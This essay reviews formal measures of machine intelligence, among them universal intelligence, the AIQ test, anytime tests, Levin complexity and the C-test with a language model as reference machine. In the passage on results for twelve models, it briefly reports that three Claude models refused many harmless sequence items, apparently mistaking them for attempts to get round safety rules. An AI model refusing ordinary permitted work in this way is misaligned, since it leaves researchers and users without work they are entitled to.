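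Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, allow punishments as well as rewards. They suggest using a machine on which every environment is exactly as complex as its mirror image, which has rewards and punishments swapped. An agent that ignores rewards then scores zero, and one that seeks punishment can have a negative score. This condition is reasonable but rules out very little. Given a suitable way of encoding environments, we can make any machine symmetric by starting each program with one extra bit that controls whether to reverse the rewards. If we did this to both machines in the example with A and B, they would still rank the agents differently. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) treats symmetry as a possible desirable property, but describes such properties as elusive.

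Alexander and Hutter also suggest that the score's dependence on the machine could be useful, because choosing a machine on which chess is easy to program would give a measure of intelligence at chess. The machine is then much like the baseline for optimisation power, an input that people have to report with the score.

Another proposal, in the forum post *Modifying Universal Intelligence Measure*, is to update the weights using data from our universe. This would reduce the weight of environments that conflict with our observations, but not of an environment that punishes an action nobody has tried, since that environment fits the data as well as an ordinary one.

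Hibbard proposed writing the environments in an ordinary programming language and setting a minimum and a maximum program length, so that no single environment dominates. The Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, a test that samples random programs in a simple language, also fixes the language in advance. Hibbard showed that we can't avoid choosing a language by treating all environments equally. If all environments with a given number of states have the same weight and none ever returns to an earlier state, every agent gets the same score, because past observations don't help predict future rewards.

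### The objection to weighting by simplicity

In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, the economists Dominitz and Manski (2025) agree that intelligence is related to making good decisions in many environments, but they reject weighting those environments by simplicity. They argue that "simplicity" is vague, and they know of no serious reason to believe simpler environments are more likely to be real. Simple particles combine into galaxies and living things, so the universe contains both simplicity and complexity.

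The charge of vagueness is only partly fair, because Kolmogorov complexity is exact once we have chosen a machine. Their other point is harder to answer. Infinitely many environments must share a finite total weight, so, as Hibbard notes, the weights must approach zero as complexity increases. This makes some preference for simplicity unavoidable, but it doesn't show that a 10-bit environment should count 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit one. Hibbard also argues that Occam's razor is a principle for choosing answers, whereas the environments are questions, and harder questions arguably deserve more weight.

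Legg and Hutter defend the weights with the example of a man who offers you twenty banknotes, one at a time. You get each of the first twelve by saying yes, but if you say yes to the thirteenth, he shoots you. Saying yes was still the intelligent choice, given what you knew. The weights are meant to reward choices like this on average, even if they sometimes end badly. This is a good defence if simple patterns usually continue in the environments we care about, an assumption that Dominitz and Manski question.

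They are especially concerned about problems that more data of the same kind can't solve. In a major US household survey, more than 40% of the answers about income are missing. Researchers often assume that people who didn't answer earn about the same as similar people who did. Surveying more people doesn't test this assumption if the new participants also leave out their incomes.

Dominitz and Manski prefer an approach from decision theory that doesn't require probabilities. A decision maker lists the possible states of the world, then discards any action if another is at least as good in every state and better in at least one. No single rule is best for choosing among the remaining actions. This approach can't rank agents across all computable environments, because Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can be discarded this way. Wherever two agents first act differently, some environment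 rewards one choice and not the other. To compare agents, we must either weight the environments or consider fewer of them.

### A scale without measurements

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, 2026) uses universal intelligence without trying to calculate it. The paper examines how AI might develop beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it describes as roughly the level of a median human on most cognitive tasks. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) would outperform large groups of experts on virtually everything people do. The paper gives the hypothetical example of tens of thousands of experts working together on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010.

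The paper calls universal intelligence a "hypothetical measure" and its own use of the score "not literal". It treats intelligence as a continuum with AIXI at the top, and argues that AGI and ASI therefore don't need precise thresholds as long as their scores are far apart.

The idea of a scale is useful even without numbers. It makes breadth part of superintelligence, which excludes a system like AlphaGo that is superhuman at only one game. It also gives a theoretical limit that doesn't depend on what humans can do. And it clarifies what to compare with AIXI. Since AIXI is a learning method, Genewein and colleagues compare it with the method used to train a language model. A fair comparison with the finished model would require giving AIXI the same training data.

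But the scale can't show where AGI and ASI fall. Both terms compare a system with people, and nobody knows what a person would score. Legg and Hutter suggested in 2007 that humans might not score much higher than some machine learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for processing sensory information. A system could outperform experts at every human task and still score lower than a person if it did worse in the simple environments that have the most weight.

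The difference between AGI and ASI could also be very small on this scale. If 16 simple environments carry 95% of the weight, the scores of two agents that do equally well in them can't differ by more than 0.05, however much better one agent is at science or engineering. The reference machine also determines whether there is a continuum at all. On Leike and Hutter's machine that rewards agents for moving right first, an agent that always makes the same first move scores either at most 0.001 or at least 0.999.

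Genewein and colleagues recognise some of these problems. They suggest that one could limit the tasks to those of current or future human interest, or give such tasks more weight, and they accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. A strict limit would invalidate many of the guarantees about AIXI. Giving tasks of human interest more weight would make the score more relevant to the paper's descriptions of AGI and ASI, but people would have to decide how much each task matters.

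The paper's forecasts use quantities that researchers can estimate. It multiplies yearly gains of about 1.5 times in hardware, 2.5 times in investment and 3 times in algorithmic efficiency, and concludes that effective computing power grows about tenfold a year. It can't convert this growth into a gain in universal intelligence, so it doesn't show whether ten times as much computing power would move a system most of the way from AGI to ASI or hardly at all.

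## Testing agents on randomly sampled environments

Nobody can calculate an agent's universal intelligence, but we can put the agent in a random sample of environments and average its rewards. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, did this with a test they called the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). Vadinský rated this test highest in his review.

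### Replacing the parts of the formula

AIQ avoids calculating the complexity-based weights in the universal intelligence formula by generating programs at random. A computer picks random bits until they form a complete program, runs the program as an environment, and records the agent's reward. A particular program of *n* bits comes up with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so short programs already appear more often, and a plain average over *N* programs is enough:

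estimated AIQ of π = (1/*N*) × Σ (reward of π in one run of program *i*).

Every program that produces an environment now adds to that environment's weight, whereas the original formula counts only the shortest. If one 10-bit program and two 11-bit programs all produce the same environment, that environment has the same weight as one produced by a single 9-bit program. This method doesn't determine how complex an environment is, because the length of the sampled program gives only an upper bound, but it avoids an enormous amount of computation. Legg and Veness report that the C-test, an earlier test that does calculate complexity, had to run over two trillion programs to find the complexity of one 15-symbol program.

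The table lists the other main substitutions. A cycle is one action by the agent and one response from the environment.

| Universal intelligence | AIQ | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Expected reward in each environment | Reward from a single run | Random error, which shrinks as the sample grows |
| All programs that eventually respond | Programs that respond within 1,000 steps in every cycle | Slow environments drop out, along with about 10% of programs |
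| Endless interaction, with a total reward of at most 1 | A fixed number of cycles, with a reward from −100 to +100 in each | The score depends on the number of cycles |
| A reference machine that the formula leaves open | A small programming language called BF | The ranking may differ in another language |

The 1,000-step limit replaces a general halting test, which is impossible. Legg and Veness raised the limit and saw no measurable effect on the scores. They also considered discounting later rewards instead of fixing the number of cycles, but this would give the least weight to the late cycles, when the agent has learned the most.

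BF has only eight instructions, such as "add one to this cell" and "move one cell to the right". Legg and Veness chose it because random programs are easy to generate in it, and they added an instruction that writes a random symbol. Each program reads the agent's recent actions from one tape and writes a reward and an observation on another. Suppose the tapes use five symbols, 0 to 4, and a program copies the agent's latest action into the reward cell. The five actions then earn −100, −50, 0, 50 and 100, and an agent can find the best one by trying each once.

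Some of the environments are more complex. Nearly 40% of the usable programs had ten symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more, because there are many more long programs than short ones, even though each one is much less likely to be sampled. Legg and Veness found programs with fewer than five symbols uninteresting, and could not work out what many of the 30-symbol programs did.

### Why a random agent scores zero

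The first bit of each program determines whether to reverse the sign of every reward. An agent that ignores its rewards, such as one that acts at random, has opposite expected rewards in the two versions of a program, so its average is zero. Without this bit, an agent could get a high score just because BF programs tended to give high rewards.

Environments that ignore the agent's actions also average zero, for every agent. If 30% of the programs were like this, even a perfect agent could not score above 70. Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, lists several kinds of program of little use in a test, including some whose rewards depend only on chance and some that overwrite the agent's action with a random symbol. He also asks how the highest score agents can achieve in practice compares with the theoretical maximum. Until this is known, we can't tell whether an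 agent that scores 55 is close to the practical limit or far below it.

### The first results

Legg and Veness tested six agents. Random picks actions at random. Freq usually picks the action with the best average reward so far and ignores its observations. Three agents use Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated value of each action in each situation. Q(0) is the basic version, Q(λ) also gives credit to earlier actions that led to a reward, and HLQ(λ) adjusts its own learning rate. The sixth agent, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures.

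Legg and Veness used five symbols and 10,000 programs for each agent except MC-AIXI, which takes much longer to run. With 100,000 cycles per program, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest score to highest: Random, Freq, Q(0), Q(λ), HLQ(λ), MC-AIXI. With fewer cycles, all the learning agents scored lower. The simpler agents stayed in the same order, but MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because its complex model takes a long time to learn. Legg and Veness tried to modify it to do well in short runs, but did not succeed.

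The highest-scoring agent therefore depends on the number of cycles, which is not part of the definition of universal intelligence. Ranking the agents in the expected order is also only weak evidence that the test is correct. Legg and Veness acknowledge that no experiment can show that an intelligence test is correct, only that an approximation of the theory behaves as it should.

### Reducing the sampling error

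Since rewards lie between −100 and 100, the standard error of an average over 10,000 independently sampled programs is at most 1 point. An error of 1 point is too large to separate agents with very close scores, and simulating even one episode can take a long time. Legg and Veness made the test about ten times faster by running it on many processor cores, and used three statistical methods to get more precision from the same number of runs.

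Stratified sampling was the most useful technique, giving roughly a fourfold improvement. It divides programs into groups by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain. The test then samples more from the groups where rewards vary most, and weights each group's average by the group's true probability. For HLQ(λ), this cut the share of sampled programs with ten symbols or fewer from almost 40% to 20%, and shifted sampling towards programs with 20 to 40 symbols.

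Testing two agents on the same programs makes it easier to compare them, because neither can benefit from an easier sample. The variance of the difference between their scores is

Var(*A* − *B*) = Var(*A*) + Var(*B*) − 2 Cov(*A*, *B*).

If two scores each have a standard error of 0.5, the standard error of their difference is 0.71 when they are uncorrelated and 0.22 when their correlation is 0.9.

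The third method runs every program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed rewards. This helped the random agent greatly, because its two results nearly cancel, but other agents typically gained less than a factor of 1.5.

All these methods improve the estimate of an agent's average reward over BF programs, but they can't reduce the difference between that average and the agent's universal intelligence on another reference machine.

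### Repeating the experiment

In *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (2018), Vadinský repeated the experiments. The table, from his 2016 slides, shows how far his best score for each agent was above or below the original score, with confidence intervals.

| Agent | 1,000 cycles | 10,000 cycles | 100,000 cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
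| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | +3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The simpler agents' scores matched the originals to within about a point, and the agents ranked in the same order. MC-AIXI scored higher than in the original tests on short runs and lower on long ones. Vadinský did not know which settings Legg and Veness had used for it, so he tried 840 combinations. At 100,000 cycles, MC-AIXI averaged 39.8 when it planned one step ahead and 49.5 when it planned two to five steps ahead. Averages for smaller groups of similar settings ranged from 26.8 to 51.9.

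A 25-point difference within one algorithm is large on this test, and Vadinský found that the best results of different agents were much closer together. AIQ therefore measures an algorithm together with its settings. An algorithm's best score also depends on how many settings someone has tried, and choosing the highest of 840 noisy scores tends to overstate how well the chosen settings perform unless someone retests them on new programs.

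Legg and Veness had reported qualitatively the same results with 2, 10 or 20 symbols as with 5, although the agents took longer to learn when there were more symbols. Vadinský found a larger effect. As the number of symbols grew, and with it the number of possible actions, every agent's score fell except Freq's. MC-AIXI's fell most, and the agents' ranking changed. He suggests that he may have tuned the agents too closely to five symbols. Giving the agents more observation cells made little difference, except to MC-AIXI.

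Both findings concern small changes within one language. If the number of symbols can change the ranking, a different language could change it too. Vadinský concluded that the test seems reliable but depends on the reference machine and is sensitive to its settings. He also thought the environments might not be complex enough, because the differences between agents were small.

A later experiment is consistent with that suspicion. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, tested Vanilla Policy Gradient (VPG) and Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), two policy-gradient methods that train a neural network to choose actions by making rewarded actions more likely. Both initially scored below Q-learning, and PPO learned faster than VPG, but with enough training all three reached similar maximum scores. With one observation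 cell and five symbols, a table of 25 entries can store a value for every observation-action pair, so a neural network may offer little advantage. Vadinský and Dvorák (2025), in *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, have since tested deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network.

### The anytime test

A year before AIQ, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed a test for people, animals and machines of any ability and speed. They called it an anytime test because the examiner can stop it at any time and get a rough score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs.

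Plain random sampling is a poor way to choose test environments. *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone* (Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2012) points out that an environment with a complexity of one bit would make up half of the sample. Many other environments would give the same reward whatever the agent did. Choosing complex programs doesn't guarantee hard environments either, since the agent may never reach the complicated part of the program.

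Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore require environments that respond quickly and in which the agent's actions can always affect its future rewards. A random agent must also average zero reward, which AIQ achieves only by pairing each program with its reverse. Their test then adapts its difficulty to the agent's ability.

This gives complex environments more weight than universal intelligence does, so the anytime test measures a different quantity. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues defend the change by comparing two agents. One solves every problem below 20 bits of complexity and none above, while the other does reasonably well in every environment. Universal intelligence would normally rank the first agent higher, but the researchers doubt that it is more intelligent.

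### People against Q-learning

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, built a simplified prototype test and gave the same exercises to 20 people (researchers, teachers and PhD students) and to a Q-learning agent. Each exercise used three to nine randomly connected cells. Two characters, Good and Evil, moved between the cells by repeating the same sequence of moves. The player was rewarded for landing on Good's cell and penalised for landing on Evil's, but had to find out which was which. Each person did seven exercises with 350 moves in total, which would take about 20 minutes.

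On a scale from −1 to 1, people averaged 0.237 and Q-learning averaged 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published test statistic implies a 95% interval for the difference from about 0.05 in favour of people to 0.09 in favour of Q-learning, so the experiment rules out a large advantage for people on these exercises.

Neither Q-learning nor the people it was compared with did especially well. No exercise in that comparison lasted more than 80 moves, so much of the score came from the period when the player was still working out the rules. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) ran Q-learning for 10,000 moves in an environment with eight cells, and the algorithm's average reward rose to about 0.63. An agent that moved to Good's cell whenever it was within reach got nearly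 0.5, although it knew from the start which character was Good. An agent that could also see where Good would go next got about 0.83.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues estimated each environment's complexity by compressing the sequence of moves that Good and Evil followed. Both Q-learning and people tended to earn lower rewards when the sequence was more complex, with correlations of −0.44 and −0.26 respectively. The complexity measure therefore partly reflected difficulty, even though the scores did not separate people from a simple algorithm.

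### What the result counts against

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was not general enough, because they don't consider Q-learning very intelligent. Daniell argued the same way against Wedgwood's temperature scale, using rough knowledge of hot metal to reject a precise measurement. The argument is reasonable here too, but risky for a test meant to be universal. If researchers reject every test on which people do badly, they make human success part of the definition of intelligence.

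The prototype's limitations partly explain the result. The researchers had tuned Q-learning by trying 400 combinations of its two settings on 1,000 random environments each. Good and Evil repeated fixed lists of moves and never reacted to the player, and the difficulty did not adapt to the player's ability. The experiment was therefore not a trial of the full anytime test. But longer exercises would not necessarily have favoured people, since Q-learning needs many moves to learn and might have gained more from the extra time.

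The result doesn't contradict the definition of universal intelligence. Legg and Hutter had already suggested that people might not score much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Veness argue that the prototype departs too far from the definition, and that its simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people. But BF programs also generate patterns that have little to do with human experience, and Legg and Veness did not test people on these programs. At four seconds per move, one run of 100,000 cycles would take a person 111 hours, and the full test uses thousands of programs.

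Insa-Cabrera and colleagues mainly blame sampling environments by simplicity, which they argue produces very simple patterns and leaves almost no room for rich interaction. This only partly explains their own result, because every player did one exercise of each size instead of mostly small ones. Their other explanation is more convincing: the exercises were independent, so people had little chance to build on what they had learned, and no other agents responded to them.

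The choice of environment can strongly affect test results. In the master's thesis *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) put several agents in the same environment without making them compete for rewards. The task was hardly any harder, but Q-learning did worse because its table needed separate entries for every arrangement of the other agents. People might have ignored the other agents, in which case this small change would have put people ahead of Q-learning.

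Legg and Veness considered using a reference machine that resembles the real world, perhaps with three-dimensional space and elementary physics. People would probably beat Q-learning easily on such a machine, partly because evolution and experience have prepared them for such environments. This test would better predict how well a system would do in our world, but it would be much harder to build, and its designers would have to decide which features of the world to include. The tie between people and Q-learning is therefore evidence mainly against the choice of environments, which the definition of universal intelligence leaves to whoever picks the reference machine.

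## Test items graded by the cost of finding the answer

A test can give each item a known difficulty instead of drawing tasks at random. Testers usually measure difficulty by failure rate, so an item that 90% of people fail counts as harder than one that 40% fail. But the failure rate depends on who took the test, changes as people or models improve, and can't rank two items that everyone fails. In 1973 the computer scientist Leonid Levin published a search method that lets testers calculate difficulty from the problem itself, before anyone attempts it.

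### Universal search and Levin complexity

Levin's universal search works on any problem where we can check a proposed answer. It runs all possible programs and gives the shorter ones more time. In round *k*, a program of ℓ bits gets 2^(*k*−ℓ) steps, so a 10-bit program runs 1,024 times as long as a 20-bit one. The whole round takes at most about 2^*k* steps. If a 20-bit program can find the answer in 1,024 steps, it finishes in round 30, by which point the search has used at most about two billion steps.

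In general, the search finds an answer within about 2^ℓ × τ steps, where τ is the running time of the program that produces it. The logarithm of this limit gives a difficulty in bits, called Levin complexity or *Kt*:

*Kt*(*x*) = min over programs *p* that produce *x* of [ℓ(*p*) + log₂ τ(*p*)].

Each extra bit of program length doubles the time universal search takes, and so does doubling the program's running time. A program that plays perfect chess by exhaustive search is short, but it runs for so long that universal search would need a huge amount of computation to find it. A specialised method may be much faster than universal search, so *Kt* is an upper limit on how hard the problem has to be.

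Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, *Kt* is computable. Suppose we have a program whose length plus the log₂ of its running time totals 30 bits. Any program with a lower total must be shorter than 30 bits and finish in under 2³⁰ steps, so we can find it by running every program shorter than 30 bits for up to 2³⁰ steps. The value still depends on the reference machine. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) points out that switching machines changes *Kt* by at most a fixed amount only if each machine can simulate the other in linear time, so that the slowdown also adds a fixed number of bits.

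### The original C-test

In 1998, José Hernández-Orallo and Neus Minaya-Collado used *Kt* to grade letter series like those in IQ tests. For their C-test (C for "comprehension"), they generated each series with a program for a very simple register machine. They found the shortest program by enumeration and used its *Kt* as the item's difficulty.

They also required each item to be *unquestionable*, meaning that no program of similar length continues the series differently. A formula that continues 2, 4, 6, 8 with 58 doesn't make that series questionable, because the formula is much longer than the obvious rule. *Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) gives *a, b, c, a* as an acceptable item, because every short program that fits it continues with *b*. It gives *a, b, b, c, c* as an unacceptable one, because two rules of about equal length continue it differently. If the *n*th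 letter appears *n* times, the next letter is *c*, but if every letter after *a* appears twice, it is *d*.

Enumeration required an enormous amount of computation because the number of candidates grows exponentially with program length. If a 15-symbol program took over two trillion runs, a 30-symbol one would take roughly 4 × 10²⁴.

*Tests of Machine Intelligence* reports another criticism, that a letter series doesn't respond to anything the test-taker does. Extending the method to interactive tasks requires deciding what to measure. Hernández-Orallo (2014), in *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, argues that difficulty comes from the complexity of the solution rather than of the task. In a letter series, the two are the same rule, so they are equally complex. But a maze with thousands of irregular rooms is complex to describe and easy to solve if turning left always leads to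 the exit.

### A language model as the reference machine

Hernández-Orallo's 2026 successor, C-test ONE, replaces the register machine with a language model. The main one is Qwen3-14B, which has 14 billion parameters and runs on a small graphics processor. A program is now a prompt in ordinary language, such as "Mediterranean countries clockwise from Italy". Its length is its code length under the model, given the part of the sequence already shown, and its running time is the number of tokens the model generates, including its reasoning:

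*Kt* = min over prompts that work of [code length of the prompt + log₂(tokens generated)].

Counting the prompt's tokens would be simpler, but with a vocabulary of about 100,000, each token would count as 17 bits, however predictable it was. Code length assigns fewer bits to common words and to hints that the sequence already suggests. If the model can continue a sequence such as 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 without a prompt, the code length is zero.

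Another model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, writes the rules. It is given a theme and target numbers of facts to retrieve (up to three) and transformations to apply (up to seven). It then writes a rule and the sequence that the rule produces. A separate copy of the same model must derive the same sequence from the rule alone. Gemini also writes shorter versions of the rule and rival rules that fit the opening terms but differ on later ones.

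One item cycles through Michelin star ratings, basic tastes and days of the week: *1 star, sweet, monday, 2 stars, sour, tuesday*, and so on. The cheapest full description costs 131.5 bits. The test rejects the item if any rival costs less than 20.6 bits more than this, because 20.6 bits is the cost of adding an exception to a rule. After five terms, a rival that just repeats those five costs only 138.9 bits, so the item isn't ready. After 13 terms, the cheapest rival has to list all of them and costs 165.0 bits, which is enough. (These costs are for descriptions written without sight of the sequence. Otherwise, "repeat the above" would be a cheap rival for every item.)

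To grade the item, Qwen3-14B sees the 13 terms and tries various prompts.

| Prompt | Code length, bits | Tokens generated | Next 20 terms correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 5,820 | No |
| basic tastes | 30.8 | 3,723 | No |
| 5 basic tastes | 31.6 | 1,184 | Yes |
| The 5 basic tastes | 39.5 | 3,136 | Yes |

The 13 terms include only four tastes, and without the number 5 the model goes back to *sweet* instead of continuing with *umami*. The successful prompt with the lowest total gives a difficulty of 31.6 + log₂ 1,184 = 41.8 bits. Several of the tested models made the same mistake that Qwen3-14B made without the hint.

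An item counts as *certified* once some prompt works. A small model can therefore grade questions that it could never answer, because it only has to follow a rule it is given, while the models taking the test have to find the rule. Of 151 items, 107 had rules that reliably reproduced their sequences. Under Qwen3-14B, 71 of these were unquestionable and 51 were certified. Hernández-Orallo estimates that producing 100 valid items and grading them with three reference machines would take about 130 hours on one graphics processor.

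### Results for twelve models

Twelve language models, from OLMo-2-7B to GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to give the next five terms of each sequence. They had three attempts per item, and all five terms had to be right. The correlation between difficulty and success across the 51 certified items was −0.79, with a 95% interval from −0.87 to −0.67.

| Difficulty, bits | Items | Success rate, all twelve models | Success rate, six strongest |
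|---|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 19 | 82% | 98% |
| 50–100 | 6 | 50% | 67% |
| 100–150 | 9 | 45% | 65% |
| 150–190 | 7 | 23% | 37% |
| Above 190 | 10 | 10% | 19% |

Hernández-Orallo defines a model's ability as the difficulty at which a fitted curve predicts a 50% success rate. The ranking by ability had a correlation of 0.76 with the ranking in Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, across the ten models that appear in both. Three Claude models refused many items, perhaps because the sequences looked like attempts to get round their safety rules, so Hernández-Orallo used versions that pass refused requests to another model. The other model gave about two fifths of the answers credited to Claude Fable 5.1.

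For GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model tested, the fitted success rate falls below one third at 190 bits, and the hardest item is at 380. Hernández-Orallo calls the range between them a "supra-intelligence window", in which the test could still measure stronger models. Five of the ten items in this range were not solved by any of the twelve models on any attempt. One of the five, at 303 bits, pairs the colours of snooker balls with numbers produced by a chain of squaring, adding digits and reversing them. Nearly all the models continued the colours correctly but got at least some of the numbers wrong.

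### What the difficulty score adds

Simpler measures predicted success almost as well. Leaving out running time changes the correlation only from −0.79 to −0.78. No grading run could exceed 12,000 tokens, so running time never adds more than 13.6 bits, while code lengths reach 367 bits. The number of characters in the rule as Gemini first wrote it has a correlation of −0.68. *Kt* has a clearer advantage where it matters most for the test, on the harder half of the items and with the six strongest models. Its correlation there is −0.48, compared with −0.31 for the length of the rule.

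The results so far support grading items by the length of the description the missing rule needs, but they provide little evidence about running time, the part of the formula that distinguishes Levin complexity from ordinary description length. Hernández-Orallo keeps running time for theoretical reasons and expects it to matter more in tasks where an agent has to reason for much longer.

An item's difficulty in bits doesn't measure how hard the models worked to solve it. One item reverses the names of the months, keeps the first three letters and adds the month's number: *yra1, yra2, hcr3, lir4, yam5*. Its difficulty is 50.3 bits, which would mean a universal search of about 10¹⁵ tokens. The six strongest models solved it on every attempt, using at most 16,000 tokens each. They must have a much better way of finding the rule than trying prompts one after another, as universal search does.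 An extra bit doubles the limit on universal search, but we can't conclude that it doubles the effort a model needs. Hernández-Orallo leaves the comparison with actual computing power to future work.

### How loose the upper bounds are

Although *Kt* is computable, nobody could check every alternative to a 200-bit prompt. C-test ONE runs only a few candidates for each item and reports the lowest *Kt* among those that work. Its difficulty scores are therefore upper bounds, just as the size of a compressed file is an upper bound on the smallest size possible.

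The error is sometimes small. For the months, the winning prompt was "Month names reversed", at 39.5 bits. "Months spelled backwards", at 37.2 bits, would probably have worked, but the program never ran it.

The error can be much larger if an item relies on something the other models can identify but the reference machine can't. One item uses the building materials of the three little pigs and the days of the week. The prompt that worked for Qwen3-14B lists them all, which brings the item to 237 bits, yet the six strongest models got it right in 78% of attempts. Another item, at 242 bits, spells out the chess pieces and the colours of the rainbow, and the same models got it right in 61% of attempts. A longer search lowered the difficulty of both items. Both are among the ten items in GPT-5.6 Sol's window.

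The score can also be too low. A rule such as "the first byte of the SHA-256 hash of *n*" takes only a few words to state, but its output looks random, so a solver could learn nothing from the sequence except by guessing the rule. C-test ONE avoids such items mainly because a language model without a calculator can't work out the hash, so no prompt succeeds. A stronger reference machine might not exclude them.

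### Whether a weak grader misjudges hard items

The smaller Qwen3-8B was too weak to grade the items well. It certified only 32 items, none above 190 bits. The correlation between its difficulty scores and success was −0.53 overall and only −0.27 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which still did well on the items Qwen3-8B rated hardest.

Qwen3-14B is better, but it is the only one of the three reference machines that certified any of the ten items above 190 bits, so we can't compare its scores for them with another machine's. Using it also excludes 20 unquestionable items, because none of the prompts it ran worked. The test can therefore include rules that are very hard to find, but not rules that take more calculation than a 14-billion-parameter model can do.

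A weak grader can also be wrong about which answer is right. One item starts *1 mary, 2 had, 3 a, 4 little, 5 lamb*, and the intended rule then goes back to *mary*. The models continued the nursery rhyme, which the test marked wrong. Hernández-Orallo later checked the 51 items and found three like this. Without those three, the correlation strengthens to −0.84.

The hardest item, at 380 bits, seems to have a similar fault. It takes words in turn from four lists of four, spells them backwards and numbers them. The models receive 13 terms, which leaves three words unseen: *future*, *cratchit* and *joy*. A reader who recognises *A Christmas Carol* might guess the first two. But the first three words of the fourth list, *silent*, *jingle* and *deck*, are the opening words of carols, and nothing in the sequence favours *joy* over *hark*. A rule with *hark* in its place would be about as short,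 so the item is questionable by the test's own standard.

Without that item, the window ends at 303 bits and is 113 bits wide instead of 190. Even with it, the evidence is weak, because GPT-5.6 Sol solved two of the ten items on most attempts and the 95% interval for that proportion runs from 3% to 56%. Its true success rate in the window could therefore be above one third. The test contains items that a small model can grade and that much stronger models mostly fail, but it would need many more such items to measure how far its scale extends above today's models.

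### Whether a language model is a less arbitrary choice

Earlier measures depended on an arbitrary choice of reference machine. A language model is easier to justify, because its measure of simplicity is closer to people's, and anyone can download the same model and repeat the calculation.

The choice of reference machine still has a large effect on single items. Phi-4-reasoning, the third reference machine, continued *o-1, o-2, o-3* without a hint, for a difficulty of 8 bits. Qwen3-14B needed the hint "US officer pay grades", for a difficulty of 66 bits. The running total of units in the daily Islamic prayers had a difficulty of 12 bits for Qwen3-14B and 103 for Phi-4-reasoning. The reversed months had a difficulty of 50 bits for Qwen3-14B, 114 for Qwen3-8B and 128 for Phi-4-reasoning.

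These differences largely cancel out across a whole test. The three machines gave nearly the same ranking of the twelve models, with correlations between 0.92 and 0.99. *A Review of Methods for Estimating Algorithmic Complexity* (2020) similarly argues that, for small abstract computers, the choice of machine matters much less in practice than theory suggests, unless someone designs the machine to distort the results.

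But the three language models presumably learned from much of the same kind of text, and so did the models they graded. Their agreement therefore doesn't show whether a reference machine trained on very different data would give similar results. Hernández-Orallo acknowledges that the items are in English and draw mostly on Western culture, and suggests using other models for other cultures. The method thus replaces an arbitrary choice of abstract computer with an arbitrary choice of training data. This matters less for ranking language models than for a scale meant to cover any intelligence.

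A reference machine also has an advantage on its own scale. On 28 items that both Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning had certified, each machine's difficulty scores predicted its own successes better than the other machine's scores did. The two sets of scores predicted the successes of the twelve other models about equally well. Hernández-Orallo therefore never ranks a reference machine alongside the models measured on its scale.

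### SuperARC and the case for removing cultural knowledge

In *SuperARC* (2026), Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues try to remove human knowledge from the test. They estimate complexity by running a very large number of small programs and counting how often each output appears. An output that makes up one in 1,024 results has an estimated complexity of about 10 bits. For longer sequences, they combine the estimates for short pieces.

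Their main test gives a model 100 short binary sequences and asks for a formula that reproduces each one. The score depends on the kind of answer:

score = δ₁ρ₁ + δ₂ρ₂/10 + δ₃ρ₃/100.

Here ρ₁ is the share of answers with a real formula, ρ₂ the share that only list the positions of the 1s, and ρ₃ the share that copy out the sequence. Wrong answers score zero. Each δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the answers compress the sequence.

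| Model | Real formula | Positions of the 1s | Copy | Wrong | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0.042 |
| Claude 3.5 | 6% | 14% | 0% | 80% | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.008 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.000 |

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues conclude that language models mostly retrieve patterns from their training data, and that newer versions are often worse at abstraction. They chose binary sequences because models scored much higher when the test included sequences of whole numbers. They attribute the higher scores to models remembering familiar sequences and their formulas, which would not demonstrate abstraction.

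Hernández-Orallo thinks shared knowledge belongs in the test. Someone who continues *William I, William II, Henry I* with the later kings and queens of England has recognised the pattern, and psychologists have long counted such knowledge as a component of intelligence. He also objects that SuperARC uses a fixed set of sequences and doesn't require them to be unquestionable. This second objection matters more for the parts of SuperARC that ask for the next digit than for the main test, where the model only has to reproduce a sequence it can see.

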